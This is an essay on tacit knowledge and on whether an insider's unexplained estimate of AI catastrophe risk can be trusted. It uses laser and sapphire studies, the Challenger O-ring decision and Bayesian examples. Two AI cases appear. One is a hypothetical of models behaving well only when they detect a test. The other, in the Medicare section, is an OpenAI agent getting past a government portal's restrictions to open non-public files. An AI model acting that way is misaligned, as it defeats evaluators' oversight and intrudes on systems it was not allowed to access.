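Collins formed his ideas by watching physicists fail to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure"). A Canadian defence laboratory operated one in 1968 and kept it secret until early 1970. The laser was neither large nor very expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to.

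In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. In *Changing Order* (1985), he added that nobody succeeded with the help of a "middle man" who had not built the laser himself.

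Some of the trouble arose because scientists concealed information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done it, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Another said he always told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth.

In other cases informants were willing to help but still misled people. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and was left with the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that communication between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

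Some of the relevant facts were also unknown to everyone. A Canadian scientist noticed that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance (roughly, its resistance to changes in current), which people then thought was unimportant. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but they could not get it to run and gave up.

### The sapphire that would not ring

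The study of 2001 concerns a measurement. When someone strikes a crystal, it rings like a bell, and its quality factor $Q$ indicates how slowly the ringing dies away. By the standard definition,

$$Q = \pi f \tau$$

where $f$ is the frequency and $\tau$ is the time in which the amplitude falls to about 37% of its starting value. Physicists wanted material with a high $Q$ for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to $4 \times 10^8$ for sapphire at room temperature. Laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland could not get above about $5 \times 10^7$. The crystals rang at around 40,000 vibrations a second, so the Moscow figure corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 53 minutes and the best figure elsewhere to less than 7.

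To measure $Q$, an experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and watches the vibration decay. The crystal can lose energy to the thread, the clamp and the remaining air. Accidental losses can happen in many more ways than accidental gains, so a clumsy experimenter will get a low reading from an excellent crystal. The Western failures were therefore weak evidence against the Russian claim, though some Western scientists came to doubt it.

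Members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and then a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high $Q$. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it but never got a $Q$ above about $2 \times 10^7$. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said, but they continued to trust him. In June 1999, after he had brought another crystal and spent another week with them, they measured a $Q$ above $10^8$. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

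The Glasgow group learned several things from the visits that they had not learned from the Russians' publications. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. He used a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the pumping time, and he hung his crystals on very short threads. The Russians had published a diagram showing a short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing. They had also published advice to put a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, but nobody can put the right amount into words. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow group found by trial and error that only some of them had suitable skin. Their leader said that, above all, they learned patience. They had been inclined to accept a reading after a morning's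 work, while Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

Collins classifies nearly all of this as concealed, mismatched, shown or unrecognised knowledge, which he would later call relational. He thinks nothing deeper passed between the two groups, because both already spoke the same "language of science". As a partial remedy, he suggests that scientists report how long a measurement took them at first and how many attempts it still takes, since people can say how hard a skill is even when they cannot describe it.

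The leader of the Glasgow group first explained his trust in Checkhov by saying that "you just know". When Collins pressed him, he said that Checkhov would predict that some change to the apparatus would make things worse, and it did. His trust therefore rested on a series of small predictions that the group had seen come true, and he could state this reason once somebody asked.

In both studies the physicists could also tell when they had acquired the knowledge, because the laser worked or the crystal rang. Without such a sign, scientists can get stuck in what Collins calls the experimenters' regress. If they dispute whether an effect exists, they cannot tell which experiments were competent until they know the correct result, and they can learn the correct result only from competent experiments. The engineer has the same problem when she judges the probability of a catastrophe. She could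 train an apprentice to feel as uneasy as she does, but neither of them could check whether she had passed on any knowledge.

Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension across Collins's work. When Collins writes about tacit knowledge, he assumes that the skill really exists, but elsewhere he treats scientific results as things that scientists settle among themselves.

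### Somatic tacit knowledge

Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. Collins's main example is balancing on a bicycle. People react too slowly to ride by following Polanyi's formula, but a robot with much faster reactions might be able to. Collins concludes that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all".

He also mentions cycling on the Moon. Gravity there is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, so a bicycle would take about $\sqrt{6}$, or 2.4, times as long to tip over. The rule for staying up would be the same, but a rider would have more time to apply it. Whether people can ride by following a rule therefore depends partly on how quickly they react and how fast the bicycle tips.

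Skilled typists similarly slow down if they pay attention to the keys. Collins treats this as a fact about human typists, though some philosophers have drawn important conclusions about expertise from it. A machine that scans a page and retypes it can follow explicit rules as fast as anyone likes. Collins therefore thinks scientists could in principle spell out all somatic knowledge, by explaining the performance or building a machine that does the same thing.

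However, Turner (2014) points out in *Introduction* that one thing can replace another in a task without working the same way inside. A robot cyclist would show that people can mechanise cycling, but not how a human rider keeps her balance.

### Collective tacit knowledge

A robot that could balance on a bicycle would still lack the knowledge needed to ride it through a city. Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* quotes Collins as saying that "to ride it in traffic we need collective tacit knowledge". A cyclist has to know when a driver's glance means he will give way and how much of the road she can take without annoying people. These conventions differ from country to country, and she learns them by riding among other people.

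Language is his other main example. No individual decides what counts as good English, and its speakers change it over time. Each speaker only "borrows" the language from the others, and someone who stopped talking to them would gradually fall behind.

Collins's argument that nobody knows how to make this knowledge explicit resembles Ryle's regress. "Rules can never contain all the rules for their own application," Collins writes. If somebody asks you to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, you will probably say 10, 12, 14, 16, but at a football match the right continuation may be "who do we appreciate?" A rule for telling these occasions apart would need another rule for when it applies, and so on. In practice, people stop looking for further rules when they reach what everyone around them takes for granted.

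Even work that seems purely manual involves some collective knowledge. Collins says that machines can do much of what a master baker does, but somebody still has to judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, which depends on what a society expects of bread. Henry gives the example of a patient who was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than her last one. She could state this judgment, but nobody could write a general formula for what counts as kindness in a doctor.

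Collins says that people cannot make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that they will not do so by small steps from what they know now. He allows that some genius might explain social life tomorrow.

In 2010 no computer program could hold a long conversation about whatever came up. Programs trained on enormous amounts of text now do so fluently, so engineers have mechanised much of what Collins considered out of reach. In his third sense of the word, English has become more explicit. But nobody can extract the conventions of English from such a program, so there has been much less progress in elaborating or explaining them. Collins could also answer that the programs borrow the language from the people who wrote the text, as every speaker borrows it from other people.

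*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) makes the more basic objection that Collins's evidence concerns only social facts, meaning facts about how people interact, and does not establish that a collective possesses anything. Cyclists in a city may all have learned from one another and have roughly matching habits, but it does not follow that they all draw on one body of knowledge.

### Objections to the classification

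Thornton objects to Collins's whole method. If mechanisation makes knowledge explicit, a woman's knowledge of how to ride becomes less tacit when an engineer in another country programs a robot to do it, even though nothing about her has changed. Thornton calls this "action at a distance" and thinks it happens because Collins is classifying tasks, while knowledge is a person's grasp of a task.

Thornton makes a similar complaint about the laser study. Early on, physicists built TEA lasers with a short lead at the top because the designs they copied had one. They did not know that a longer lead would have had too much inductance. Collins presents this as a case of people not knowing what they know, but Thornton replies that nobody seems to have known anything about the lead.

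Collins had partly answered this in advance. He told his reviewers that he is interested in knowledge as "stuff" that passes between people, and that if he can ride a bicycle, he knows how to, whether or not he knows how he does it. But he also says that only humans know things, and he admitted that he had not fully reconciled this with treating knowledge as stuff.

Thornton seems to be right about the lead, but the example is still useful. Physicists copied lasers that worked, and lasers with long leads didn't, so the habit of making short leads survived for a physical reason. Opinions about an AI catastrophe also pass from colleague to colleague, but an office full of pessimists or optimists can go on working for years, and so far nothing has tested their opinions the way switching on a laser tested its design.

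Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, question both the definition of relational knowledge and its name. The name fits some cases badly. A potter who has not noticed that her wet thumb matters would be just as unaware of it if she were the last person alive, so her ignorance has little to do with her relations to other people. Soler and Zwart propose another name and recommend that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit specify for whom, when, and in which of the four senses of "explicit". A secret, for example, is tacit only for outsiders, because the people who share it may discuss it every day. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, likewise thinks that relational knowledge deserves more attention than Collins gives it, because it shows how unclear the line between tacit and explicit is.

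Soler and Zwart also point out that Collins seems to have no place for tacit knowledge that is intellectual and belongs to one individual. This matters for the engineer, who might learn over ten years to tell from a model's answers that it is pursuing something its makers did not intend. Her ability is neither a secret she is keeping nor a bodily skill, and her society does not share it. Collins might call it relational knowledge that she has not yet recognised, but that assumes she could eventually put it into words.

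Charles Lowney, one of the two reviewers to whom Collins replied, worries about the sharp division between what people can and cannot make explicit. In *Ineffable, Tacit, Explicable and Explicit*, Lowney counts eight grades of "cannot" in Collins's book, from inconvenient to impossible, and complains that Collins still sorts knowledge into only two categories. If the truly tacit is what nobody could ever express, a sceptic may dismiss it as nonsense and conclude that only mechanical processes remain. Lowney wants to include knowledge that people can express indirectly, or can keep expressing without ever finishing.

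Collins replied that something nobody can express is not nonsense if it has consequences. He compared social life to Newton's gravity, which people could not see or touch but whose effects were obvious. He also thought Lowney had misread him by treating a craftsman's skill as an example of just one kind of tacit knowledge, since most activities involve all three. A martial artist needs a trained body, but he also relies on collective knowledge to recognize that hitting his opponent with a baseball bat would not be a *right* move, even though he could win that way.

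Henry's review is much friendlier. His main reservation is that Collins dismisses the study of how people come to know things, which was Polanyi's concern. A doctor choosing a treatment gains little from hearing which kind of tacit knowledge she is using, because she relies on all three kinds in the same way.

### What each kind can be about

The engineer's tacit knowledge is relevant to her listeners' probability only if it concerns something that bears on a catastrophe. Somatic knowledge, in Collins's sense, doesn't meet this condition, because it is about bodily performance, such as how to stay upright or where to move one's fingers. The engineer may type well without looking at the keys, but she would type just as well whether or not a catastrophe was coming, so her skill has a likelihood ratio of 1. Even a complete scientific explanation of how she types would not be evidence about a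 catastrophe.

Two cases might seem to be exceptions. Henry illustrates somatic knowledge with a patient who cannot say when her rash began, because she cannot feel the small changes in temperature and antibodies that cause it. Her body carries information that a machine could read, but the information is about her body, and it is doubtful whether she *knows* it. The other case is a gut feeling, which people feel in the body but which may be a response to something outside it. Its worth then depends on the judgment behind it, not on any bodily skill.

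The engineer's knack for reading a model's answers fits better in the gap that Soler and Zwart found than under somatic knowledge, because Collins's examples of somatic knowledge are all performances. His definition does mention brains as well as bodies, so someone might still classify her knack as somatic. It would then be somatic knowledge about the world, and the argument from typing would not apply to it.

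Relational knowledge can be about anything people can tell one another, including an unpublished test result or a company's plans. Collective knowledge can be about the world too. People who have worked in an industry for years may know which promises its companies tend to keep, even if none of them can say how they know. If the engineer has either sort of knowledge, it could bear on her 15%. To find out which sort it is, her friend could go through a month of transcripts with her, as Henry did with his doctors and their films, and see how much she can tell him. Asking her how the knowledge feels won't tell him which sort it is.

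## The view that untold evidence can support a number

An engineer who keeps quiet because of a confidentiality agreement can defend her 15% by saying that she has evidence, and that evidence supports a credence whether or not its holder shares it. A doctor who has seen a patient's scan should be more confident of the diagnosis than a visitor who has not, even if she does not show him the scan. The formula for updating odds has no term for who else has heard the evidence.

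This defence covers relational tacit knowledge, which a person could put into words but has not. If the engineer's number is based on such knowledge, it may be as good as one based on published tests, but her listeners cannot easily check whether it is.

### Three observations or one rumour

Suppose the engineer starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Over a year, three acquaintances at different companies tell her in confidence that a model behaved well only when it seemed to know that a test was under way. She judges each report to be twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. If the reports are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

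$$\frac{1}{19} \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = \frac{8}{19}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{8}{8+19} \approx 30\%$$

Reports are "independent" here if, whether we assume that a catastrophe is coming or that none is, learning of one report doesn't change the probability of the others.

But the three acquaintances may all have heard the same story from the same man at a conference. Then the engineer has one piece of evidence, heard three times, and her odds should rise only to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. If two of the reports are independent and the third is a repeat, her probability should be about 17%.

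If the engineer knows that each acquaintance saw a different model misbehave, she is entitled to her 30%. Her friend, who hears only the number, cannot question the acquaintances. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the reports are independent and that they all repeat one rumour. His estimate should be below the halfway point of about 20%, because three matching reports are much more likely to come from one rumour than from three separate observations.

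For example, suppose each report has a probability of 40% if a catastrophe is coming and 20% if not. Three independent reports have probabilities of 6.4% and 0.8%, while a rumour that reaches her three times has probabilities of 40% and 20%. Averaging the two possibilities gives 23.2% and 10.4%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, so the friend's probability of a catastrophe should be only 10.5%. Other values for each report would change this figure, but it stays below 15% as long as the first value is double the second.

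The problem is worse when several insiders speak, because their numbers don't show whether they share evidence. Suppose three engineers who all started at 5% each say 30% after seeing three independent reports, each of which doubles the odds. If they all saw the same three reports, a listener who also started at 5% and trusts them should say 30% too. If each engineer saw three different reports, and all nine are independent, the evidence multiplies the odds by 512 and the listener should say 96%, even though the engineers' answers still average 30%.

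The example also assumes that the engineer started at 5% and that each report doubles the odds of a catastrophe. Doubling is right only if models behave this way twice as often when a catastrophe is coming as when none is, and nobody has a record of either frequency. Keeping her reports secret does not make them weaker evidence, but publishing them would not establish how strong they are. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers did have a record from which they could have worked out how strong their evidence was.

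### The night before the launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. The boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. At ignition the pressure bent the joint and widened the gap the rings had to fill. If the primary ring failed to seal, the secondary ring was supposed to. But Boisjoly explains in *Telecon Meeting* that this backup was dependable only for about the first 170 milliseconds and would very probably fail after 330 milliseconds.

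Rubber hardens and grease thickens in the cold, so he expected the primary ring to seal more slowly, perhaps so slowly that the backup would no longer work. He later compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

On 27 January 1986, engineers expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at the next morning's launch. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, they had been at 53°F (12°C). Boisjoly had inspected the boosters from that flight and found that gas had got past the primary rings in two joints. The grease behind those rings was "jet black" along an 80-degree arc of one joint and a 110-degree arc of the other.

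That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah spoke by phone with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida. The engineers presented their charts and recommended against launching below 53°F. The NASA officials repeatedly asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. "I couldn't quantify it," he told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, but he had said he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rubber springs back into shape. When he mentioned this on the call, his general manager gave him a scolding look.

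Boisjoly's argument met reasonable objections. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left much more black grease. One of Thiokol's own charts listed tests at 30°F in which no gas leaked, but Boisjoly considered them irrelevant because the test rig was a solid block of metal that could not bend as a real joint does.

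George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease.

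Neither succeeded. The senior manager, Jerry Mason, told the vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation.

Lund later explained that the Thiokol side had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. No such proof was possible. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that even on the flight itself, five of the six joints held.

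The other joint leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. The engineers had rightly feared a leak, but experts had told them that a leaking booster would explode at ignition, so as the shuttle cleared the tower, Bob Ebeling whispered to his colleague Boisjoly that they had just dodged a bullet.

### The arguments NASA would accept

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of this decision and concluded that it was a mistake made by people who were following the rules. Vaughan (1997) writes in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that in NASA's engineering culture, hunches and intuition were welcome in the laboratory but not in launch decisions, which required quantitative analysis. The 53°F limit was the temperature of the coldest flight so far, which had also had the worst damage, and was not based on any calculation.

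Vaughan also thinks the engineers presented their case badly. Their charts set a limit of 53°F but included the successful tests at 30°F and the damage at 75°F, and some of the charts had already appeared in presentations that recommended flying. She reports that some engineers favoured the launch, and that all but two agreed that the analysis was flawed. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room in Utah spoke in favour of launching. Both accounts may be right, since an engineer who favoured the launch could have kept quiet.

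People also kept quiet that night about ordinary information that they could have passed on in one sentence. When Thiokol came back on the line with its new recommendation, NASA's managers asked whether anyone had anything to add. Nobody in Utah spoke, so the people in Alabama and Florida did not learn that engineers in Utah still objected. The engineers did not know that the people there had expected a cancellation, or that the most senior decision-maker in Alabama had begun to list the people he would have to call.

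The Commission blamed managers for failing to report the O-ring trouble upwards. Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that the structure of the organisation did more to hide the danger than any individual. People throughout NASA knew that the rings were being damaged, but they relied on the booster engineers and managers to assess how serious the damage was, and that group had repeatedly judged it acceptable. Each launch went through four levels of review, and the higher levels worked from the lower levels' analysis. Four approvals could therefore look like four independent observations when they were largely repeats of one.

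### A probability from records already on file

NASA was reluctant to put numbers on such risks at all. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, said that "statistics don't count for anything."

When people did give numbers, their estimates differed enormously. Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

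The obvious reference class was earlier rocket flights. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature designs, and something below 1 in 100 possible with special care. He doubled these figures because a shuttle had two boosters. NASA's officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. They said that for crewed flights they relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probability. So the managers also claimed judgment that went beyond the statistics, and they judged the shuttle extremely safe. Feynman asked why, in that case, the engineers' judgment was so different.

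NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' figure. But engineers did not always agree, so anyone relying on their judgment would have had to know which ones to trust. Engineers at the manufacturer estimated the probability of a main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's centre in Alabama at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

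In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used records from 23 earlier flights to work out what the engineers could have said about the O-rings. The opening of their paper, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, describes a mistake in the data that people discussed the night before the launch. The data covered only the seven flights on which heat had damaged an O-ring in one of these joints. Damage had occurred at both ends of the temperature range, so the seven flights showed no clear effect of cold. People had left out the 16 undamaged flights because they thought these carried no information about temperature.

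In fact they carried most of it. All 16 took place at 66°F or above. With them included, every one of the four flights below that temperature had damage, compared with three of the 19 others. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. (This overstates the case somewhat, because someone chose to look at the four coldest flights after seeing the data.)

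Dalal and his colleagues fitted a curve to data from the flights and combined it with estimates of how damage leads to complete failure. They estimated at least a 13% probability of catastrophic joint failure for a launch at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. The 13% figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve, because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of 31°F. After the accident, the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit also used the O-rings as a worked example of estimating such risks.

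The engineers' concern looked to NASA like intuition, but there was data behind it that nobody had put together. This supports the view that an unexplained judgment can have good evidence on its side. But Boisjoly told the managers nearly everything he knew and showed them the photographs. The missing flights were in records that both sides could have consulted, and there is no sign that he had used them to reach his opinion. He concluded that cold made a launch more dangerous from the grease he had seen and his understanding of how rubber behaves. Estimating the risk at something like 13% required the flight records.

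The accident does not show that 13% was the right number either. With a 13% chance of disaster, the shuttle was still likely to return safely, and Boisjoly's managers might then have remembered him as an alarmist. People tell his story because the launch ended in disaster, and there is no similar literature about engineers whose worries came to nothing.

### A difference of degree

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the Challenger case is a fair guide to AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species.

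Price considers the objection that Thiokol's engineers could rely on probabilities grounded in evidence, while nobody can do so for AI. He replies that this is a difference "of degree", because the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. In risk management generally, he says, people have to use imprecise, contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgments, because they have nothing better when doing nothing is itself a choice.

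He is right that there is no sharp line. The 13% came from a small number of flights and a long extrapolation, and nobody had calculated even that by the night before the launch. But a difference of degree can still be very large. Engineers could measure the O-ring damage from seven earlier flights and look for an effect of temperature, which had varied from flight to flight. They also broadly agreed on how a leak would happen, and the leak that destroyed Challenger was a worse case of something they had already seen. A reference class of nearly 2,900 rocket flights gave them a rough check on the answer.

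People have almost none of this for an AI catastrophe, and they do not even agree that the incidents so far lie on the same scale as one. Price acknowledges that Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the parts whose failure they predicted, while AI researchers are warning about systems that do not exist yet.

Price does not need an accurate number for his own purpose. If the limit is one in ten million, 9.5% and 30% are both far above it, and he can leave open whether a warning needs a number at all. He relies more on numbers when he answers the worry that his principle would let any sufficiently horrible story stop any project. He says this is not a problem for AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". He takes those probabilities at face value, but the engineer's friend wants to know whether they have any basis.

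### The Medicare files

A 2026 case shows that companies sometimes have evidence about AI that the public lacks. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, was researching public medical spending in Australia. It got past restrictions on a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to 19 June. OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity, had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September.

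The public learned of the breach about two weeks later. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

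For about four weeks, some people at OpenAI had evidence that nobody outside the company had. Suppose one of them had said in late August that an AI agent would very probably turn out to have broken into a government website. Her listeners might have thought she was just anxious, because she could not mention that she knew of a case.

Comparing forecasts from before and after a disclosure could partially test such claims. If an insider is more worried than outsiders because of a fact she is hiding, then outsiders should raise their estimates towards hers when the fact comes out, and hers should stay the same. A forecaster whose estimate jumps on the day of the news probably did not have the evidence beforehand. The test works only for secrets that eventually come out, and only if insiders have recorded their estimates.

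The Medicare breach is good evidence about the probability of further incidents. It shows that an agent can break into a government site during ordinary research, and that the company can take weeks to notice. It also suggests that there may have been other breaches the public has not heard about, so anyone who estimates the rate from news reports will probably underestimate it.

A break-in to a website by an AI agent is only weak evidence that a catastrophe is coming. An agent that pursues its task too single-mindedly might break in whether or not anyone can keep its successors under control. Suppose the probability of such a breach is 90% if a catastrophe is coming and 75% if none is. These values are invented, but they reflect that a breach is likely in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and someone who started at 5% should move to about 6%.

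She also cannot multiply by 1.2 for every new incident. The Medicare breach in June and the attack on Hugging Face in July both involved OpenAI's systems, and the same weakness in the company's training or security may have led to both. If so, the attack adds less to what she already knew from the breach than an unrelated incident would.

She would also have to decide how far a breach of this kind is from a catastrophe. Dalal and his colleagues had to extend their curve a long way, to 22 degrees below the coldest flight, but they could measure that distance. Nobody has a comparable scale for measuring how far an agent that opens files on a statistics portal is from one that takes control away from humanity.

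## The view that an expert's trained judgment can support a number

Suppose the engineer has shown her friend every transcript that worries her, as Boisjoly showed his managers the photographs of blackened grease, and her friend still finds them harmless. She might tell him that they would look different if he had spent ten years reading transcripts. On this defence, she and her friend have the same evidence, but she is better trained to judge what it means, and her 15% comes from that judgment.

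### The radiologist and the student

In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi (1958) makes the best case for trusting an expert's trained judgment. He describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays in a darkened room, where a radiologist comments on the shadows of a patient's chest on a screen. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs, with a few blotches between them, and suspects that the experts are making the rest up. After some weeks of listening and looking at new cases, he begins to see the lungs, and then scars and signs of disease.

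The student and the radiologist were looking at the same screen, and the scars were there from the start. The radiologist could not have given the student a complete list of the features that distinguish a scar from a harmless shadow. Yet her diagnosis depended on the state of the patient's lungs, and a surgeon might later find out whether she was right.

Polanyi also thinks that such an expert is responsible for what she says. He calls comprehension "a responsible act claiming universal validity", and he holds that only claims that could be false can convey objective knowledge. A radiologist who says that there is a scar is therefore claiming that everyone ought to agree, not just reporting her impression of the picture, and she accepts the risk of being wrong. The engineer could likewise say that 15% is her considered view of a matter of fact and that she takes responsibility for it.

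But a quack can take responsibility just as sincerely. Jha, a scholar of Polanyi's work, grants that people can challenge Polanyi's criteria for separating valid theories from abortive ones, which include making a claim "with universal intent". A better reason for patients to trust the radiologist is that her profession has used operations and autopsies to correct its mistakes for over a century.

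Polanyi thought that this sort of judgment could reach well beyond what anyone had checked. He wrote of a "tacit foreknowledge of yet undiscovered things", a phrase Malik quotes. His example was the followers of Copernicus, who were rightly convinced that the Earth really goes round the Sun for well over a century before Newton explained why, though they could not have proved it. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot was just as convinced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Dozens of other scientists reported seeing the effects of N-rays, but the radiation did not exist.

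Polanyi himself did not think connoisseurship was better than measurement. He observed that when connoisseurs survive in science or industry, it is because nobody has managed to replace them with a measurement, which would give the same result in anyone's hands. Sometimes a good description is enough. According to *tacit knowledge* (2020), a blog post on the subject, a newly qualified chick-sexer needs four to six weeks of training to sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy. The psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar, in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), showed photographs of chicks to people with no training at all, who sexed about 60% of them correctly. Then they told these people where to look and whether to expect a bulge or a flat surface. Accuracy rose to 84%, about the same as that of professionals who judged the same pictures. (The professionals are much better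 with live chicks, which they can also handle.)

### Polanyi on probability

In the second chapter of *Personal Knowledge*, on probability, Polanyi starts from the fact that a statement of probability does not rule anything out. A fair die has about a one in 60 million chance of landing on six ten times in a row, so ten sixes in a row do not contradict the statement that the die is fair. *Probability*, an online summary of the passage, explains that a contradiction arises only when a person decides that some possibility is too improbable to take seriously. Even then, people usually give up a statement of probability gradually, after a series of disappointments.

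Statisticians have rules for deciding when to reject a hypothesis, such as when the data would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring if the hypothesis were true. But people had to use judgment to choose 5%, and they still need it to decide when to make an exception.

A follower of Bayes would say that arithmetic can do much of what Polanyi leaves to personal appraisal. Suppose that one die in a thousand is loaded so that it always shows six. After five sixes in a row, the odds that this die is loaded are

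$$\frac{1}{999} \times 6^5 \approx 7.8$$

or nearly eight to one. If only one die in a million were loaded, five sixes would leave the odds below one in a hundred. So the calculation says exactly when to become suspicious, once someone has supplied a figure for how common loaded dice are and a list of the ways in which a die can be loaded. With dice, a person can get both by examining a lot of dice. The engineer has no such stock of cases, and for her Polanyi's point largely survives.

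Polanyi also discusses the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose *Treatise on Probability* (1921) treats probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. Keynes thought that people can perceive this relation directly in simple cases, much as they see that one proposition follows from another. He also thought that many probabilities have no numerical value. Polanyi objects that a relation between propositions is not an assertion. To assert something, a person has to judge that the evidence is relevant and sufficient, and then commit herself.

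Rules for weighing evidence can help, but Polanyi considers them maxims, which take skill to apply, so two scientists may follow the same rules and reach different conclusions. In a 1952 lecture quoted in Mullins's *An Introduction to Michael Polanyi's Gifford Lectures*, Polanyi spoke of maxims "for the proper application of which we assume the ultimate responsibility".

In the chapter's last section, on the grading of confidence, Polanyi distinguishes the probability given in a statement from the confidence with which someone asserts it. A weather forecaster, for example, may say firmly or hesitantly that there is a 30% chance of rain. Polanyi allows that this confidence comes in degrees, but he does not seem to have thought that it could be a number, and he gives no procedure for turning it into one.

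Someone sympathetic to him might argue that the engineer can't put a number on every level of her confidence. If she said she was 80% confident in her 15%, she would be asserting the 80% with some further degree of confidence, and at some point she has to assert something without attaching a number. This is true, but her confidence can still have a numerical value that she doesn't assert, just as a man can weigh 70 kilograms without asserting that he does. Frank Ramsey, a mathematician and philosopher at Cambridge, proposed in *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926) to measure a person's degree of belief by the bets she would accept. He also reported that he could not perceive Keynes's logical relations, and suspected that other people couldn't either.

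So Polanyi gives the engineer a reason to be confident without a proof, but no reason to say 15% instead of 5% or 40%.

### When intuition deserves trust

McKinsey's interview *Strategic decisions* introduces the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein as representatives of opposing schools. Kahneman studied the mistakes people make in judging probabilities, and Klein studied how firefighters and intensive-care nurses make good decisions in a hurry. After several years of argument, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that intuitive expertise requires an environment regular enough to be predictable and enough opportunity for the expert to learn its regularities.

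Nurses in a ward for premature babies meet both conditions. Infections in newborn babies follow a pattern, and the nurses see many babies and learn within a day or two which of them are ill. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they could not explain how, but researchers who asked them about particular cases were able to list the cues they used, some of which were not in medical textbooks.

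A stock picker may get plenty of feedback and still learn little, because the price already reflects most of what she could notice, so she fails the first condition. Some stock pickers will still do well for several years by luck, and they will feel as skilled as the nurses do.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century New York physician who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions would have scored as remarkably accurate, but they came true because he was spreading the disease.

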